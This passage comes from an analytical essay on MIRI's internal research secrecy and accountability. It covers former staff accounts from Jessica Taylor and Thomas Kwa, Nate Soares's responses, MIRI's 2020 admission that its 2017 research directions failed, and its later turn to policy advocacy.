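Taylor writes that MIRI became very secretive about research after its leaders came to believe that AGI might arrive soon. Many researchers were working on secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. She says she and others were told not to ask colleagues what they were working on. They were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. She also says that someone discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, on the grounds that discussing the question seriously would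 make it arrive sooner.

The rule against asking colleagues about their research keeps them from having to refuse to answer. If researchers normally answer such questions, a refusal reveals that a secret project exists. Military and intelligence organisations similarly give people only the information they need for their own work, because even trustworthy people sometimes reveal things by accident.

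But such a rule makes staff much worse judges of the organisation. A researcher who doesn't know what a colleague is working on cannot tell whether that colleague has been stuck for six months. Only the executive who connects people can see all the work, and that executive may be the person with the most invested in the project. The rule also fits badly with Soares's 2018 argument that secrecy from outsiders would let researchers discuss half-formed ideas freely with each other. Taylor had already left by then, though, and MIRI may have relaxed its internal rules.

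Soares replied that he thought she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that she had misunderstood or misconstrued some of their conversations. His examples concerned MIRI's strategy, not its rules on secrecy. He added that another commenter's recollections more or less matched his own. That commenter agreed that MIRI had become secretive about research, but only "to some extent".

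After Taylor published a second post, Soares commented that many of her claims seemed "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". Other commenters complained that she presented her own inferences as things that had happened. Taylor replied that nobody perfectly remembers events from several years ago, and she acknowledged a factual error. She also said she did not believe MIRI's private research was as good as its earlier published work, though she allowed that disillusionment might have affected her opinion. She had left MIRI before most of that research took place, so she was judging it as an outsider.

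Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose alignment research MIRI funded, was not a MIRI employee and did not know its secrets. The internal secrecy in Taylor's account worried her most. She could see why only some employees should know certain things, but she found it very extreme to make people go through an executive because even the existence of a project was considered too dangerous to mention. She wanted MIRI's supporters to know about rules like this. She thought MIRI was overconfident about its ability to steer in the right direction without outside criticism.

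Kosoy also suggested that an organisation could keep technical ideas secret while being much more open about its management and high-level plans. MIRI's arguments for secrecy support this division fairly well, because a rule about who may talk to whom does not help anyone build a more capable AI and takes little time to explain. Conjecture, another organisation working on AI alignment, later published its internal policy on hazardous information, partly to encourage accountability. When the rules are public, employees can point out when their managers break them, and funders can ask whether the rules do more harm than good.

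### Thomas Kwa's account

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is an interview by two LessWrong users with Thomas Kwa, who worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, part-time for the second half. His small team, loosely mentored by Soares, began by studying why methods for aligning AI might fail as systems became more capable, and ended up looking for basic insights into how goal-directed thinking works. This was a new project with new people, two years after the 2017 directions had failed, but the secrecy was similar.

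Soares spent one week in six with the team, for about four hours a day. According to Kwa, he did not share most of his detailed ideas because they were close to insights that could advance capabilities. Soares reportedly saw some benefit in sharing them but thought the team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk. Anything he shared had to stay within the group unless he approved its release. Members could use their own judgement about sharing their own ideas.

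That distinction was hard to apply. The project was meant to help the team absorb Soares's way of thinking, so almost every idea they had drew partly on his. Before sharing anything, members would have needed a long conversation about which insights it touched on and where those had come from. Kwa says that this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all. Soares had expected nondisclosure to save researchers from constantly worrying about what was safe to say, but in this case members still had to worry about what they could say outside the group.

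The team therefore got outside criticism late. When the members talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had by then left MIRI, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa says he would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists to leave easy discoveries to make. Shlegeris could make this criticism after just a conversation, and a confidential reviewer could have made a similar one in the first few months.

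Kwa thought the team had been too cautious. MIRI feared that its outlook would spread from other alignment researchers to companies such as OpenAI and speed up their work, but he did not think there was enough evidence for this. He also argued that a team that is stuck probably has little worth hiding and a lot to gain from advice. He would have shared ideas until the team began to produce impressive results, then gone private. Under its policy, MIRI instead withheld results until there was a reason to release them. Soares could object that by the time a result looks impressive, the published steps leading up to it may be enough for others to finish the work. That objection is stronger for a team making progress than for one that has spent months abandoning approaches.

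His colleagues disagreed with parts of this. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in 2023, found the security rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, though he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Peter Barnett's view fell between theirs. Vivek Hebbar, who had started the collaboration, was still somewhat excited about a direction he had taken up that summer and credited Soares's mentoring for it. Soares wrote that he did not share the hopes driving the project. He said he had offered money but had been reluctant to give much of his own time, and that Hebbar had persuaded him to try a compromise.

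Because of this conversation, outsiders know much more about why a one-year project of a few people disappointed its members than about why MIRI's largest programme failed. They can compare four participants' opinions and the mentor's reply, but they do not get the technical content. Kwa says at one point that he is being vague because he is unsure how much Soares would want him to share.

The conversation also contains a little second-hand evidence about earlier years. One interviewer had heard former MIRI employees complain that they could not think clearly about a problem when they saw only their own piece of it, and Kwa had heard similar things. These employees may have been engineers on the 2017 directions, but neither man says so. If they were, even the staff who built the software might not have been able to tell whether the programme as a whole was working.

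### A failure that MIRI reported itself

The best evidence that MIRI could correct itself is its voluntary admission in December 2020. Researchers rarely publish their failures, and if MIRI's leaders had written a third cheerful progress report, no outsider could have contradicted them.

After the failure, MIRI said that some staff were leaving because the organisation was moving away from the kind of work that suited them, while others would try to rescue the project or move to different experiments. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter, explaining that it had already received strong support and would wait to make its case to donors until its plans were more solid. An organisation that cared mainly about income would probably have asked for money first and mentioned the failure afterwards.

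Early in the pandemic, many MIRI researchers moved to houses in the countryside, where they lived and worked together. They found that they discussed research faster, ran experiments that addressed their disagreements more directly, and changed their minds more often. MIRI gave this as the reason for the timing of its move away from the 2017 directions, which it called the biggest resulting change. Constant discussion among a few colleagues therefore did some of what an outside forum would have done.

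But in Bovens's terms, MIRI's leaders were both the actor and the forum, because the people who had chosen the project also judged it. They decided when to explain, what to explain and what should happen next. Many of the consequences fell on the engineers, most of whom left, while Soares remained executive director until 2023. Keeping him may have been the right decision, as he had been honest about the failure and the board may have seen no better candidate.

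The correction also depended partly on luck, since MIRI did not plan the pandemic or the move to the countryside. If those months of intense discussion helped to end a failing project, the same discussions in 2019 might have ended it sooner. MIRI spent about $13.4 million in 2019 and 2020, some of it on other programmes, though the 2017 directions were its largest focus. An outside review at the end of 2019, when Soares had already said that progress was slower than expected, would have cost little by comparison, whether or not it changed anything.

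### What other researchers could learn from the failure

Others can learn from a scientific failure if they can find out what went wrong. The forum post *a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field* complains that, because of MIRI's secrecy, nobody really knows what it has tried in some areas of research, what failed, or why. It calls the secrecy understandable and the staff good, and notes that Yudkowsky had publicly labelled some papers on corrigibility as failures. Readers could study those papers because they were published, but for the 2017 research directions they had only Soares's three possible explanations.

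MIRI could have helped readers judge why its research fell short without giving away its ideas. If the staff had carried out a good plan badly, their records would probably show missed deadlines and software that never worked as intended. If the problem was too hard, the parts might have worked while each solution exposed another difficulty just as large. If the theory was wrong, the experiments would probably have run properly but contradicted it. A page on how far the software got, how the staff divided their time and how many experiments contradicted the theory would have narrowed the possibilities considerably without describing any algorithm.

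Soares may not have known the answers in enough detail, because a small team that keeps changing its plans does not always keep good records. MIRI also had a reason to wait. In December 2020 some researchers still hoped to rescue the project, and Soares still had some hope in the theory, so a final account of the project might have been misleading. But this reason weakens with each year without a rescue.

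MIRI's own newcomers may have missed the lessons too. In 2022, Kwa's team was looking for insights into cognition, a subject close to one of the 2017 themes, and Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from them. Whether he also withheld what he had learned from the earlier failure is unknown. If he did, even people MIRI paid to work on a related problem had to start without that knowledge.

### MIRI after 2020

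For two years after the admission, MIRI looked for more promising plans. It supported agent foundations and the 2017 programme on a smaller scale, and published long discussions of why it thought the world was in serious danger. In the comments under Soares's reply to Taylor in 2021, one reader complained that MIRI couldn't decide whether it was an advocacy group or a research organisation. Another replied that it was clearly a research organisation, because it had said almost nothing in public for four years.

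That soon stopped being true. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on training the largest AI models. Malo Bourgon became chief executive later that year, and in January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. MIRI had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argues for a halt.

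This work is far easier for MIRI's supporters to judge than the research. They can read the book, listen to the interviews and see whether politicians take up the proposals. They still cannot easily tell how much of any change in opinion is due to MIRI, but that is true for anyone who funds a campaign. The 2024 announcement also included a dissent from a staff member, who thought that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and should remain a substantial focus. Donors could therefore weigh both sides of a disagreement within MIRI about its strategy.

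The new strategy did not make MIRI more accountable for the old research. In 2018 Soares had justified withholding results partly on the grounds that MIRI could decide later, when it knew more, whether to release them. The end of the programme in 2020 and the change of strategy in 2023 were natural times to decide, but MIRI did not mention reviewing the unpublished work for release when it announced either one.

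MIRI's present views give reasons both for and against releasing the research. MIRI said in its 2024 announcement that the release of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some of its people think it more plausible that developers could build catastrophically dangerous AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. Soares had conceded in 2018 that withholding theoretical insights matters less in that case, so by his own argument the old results are now less dangerous to publish. But he and Yudkowsky now also believe that people should not attempt to align such systems until they have found ways to become more intelligent. Anyone who believes that will expect little benefit from giving today's researchers another idea to work on.

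Researchers still working on AI alignment would see a greater benefit in releasing the work, particularly if they are considering an alternative to gradient descent and want to know what happened to MIRI's attempt. They have no forum to make that case. MIRI alone decides whether to release the work, and it has set no date for deciding.
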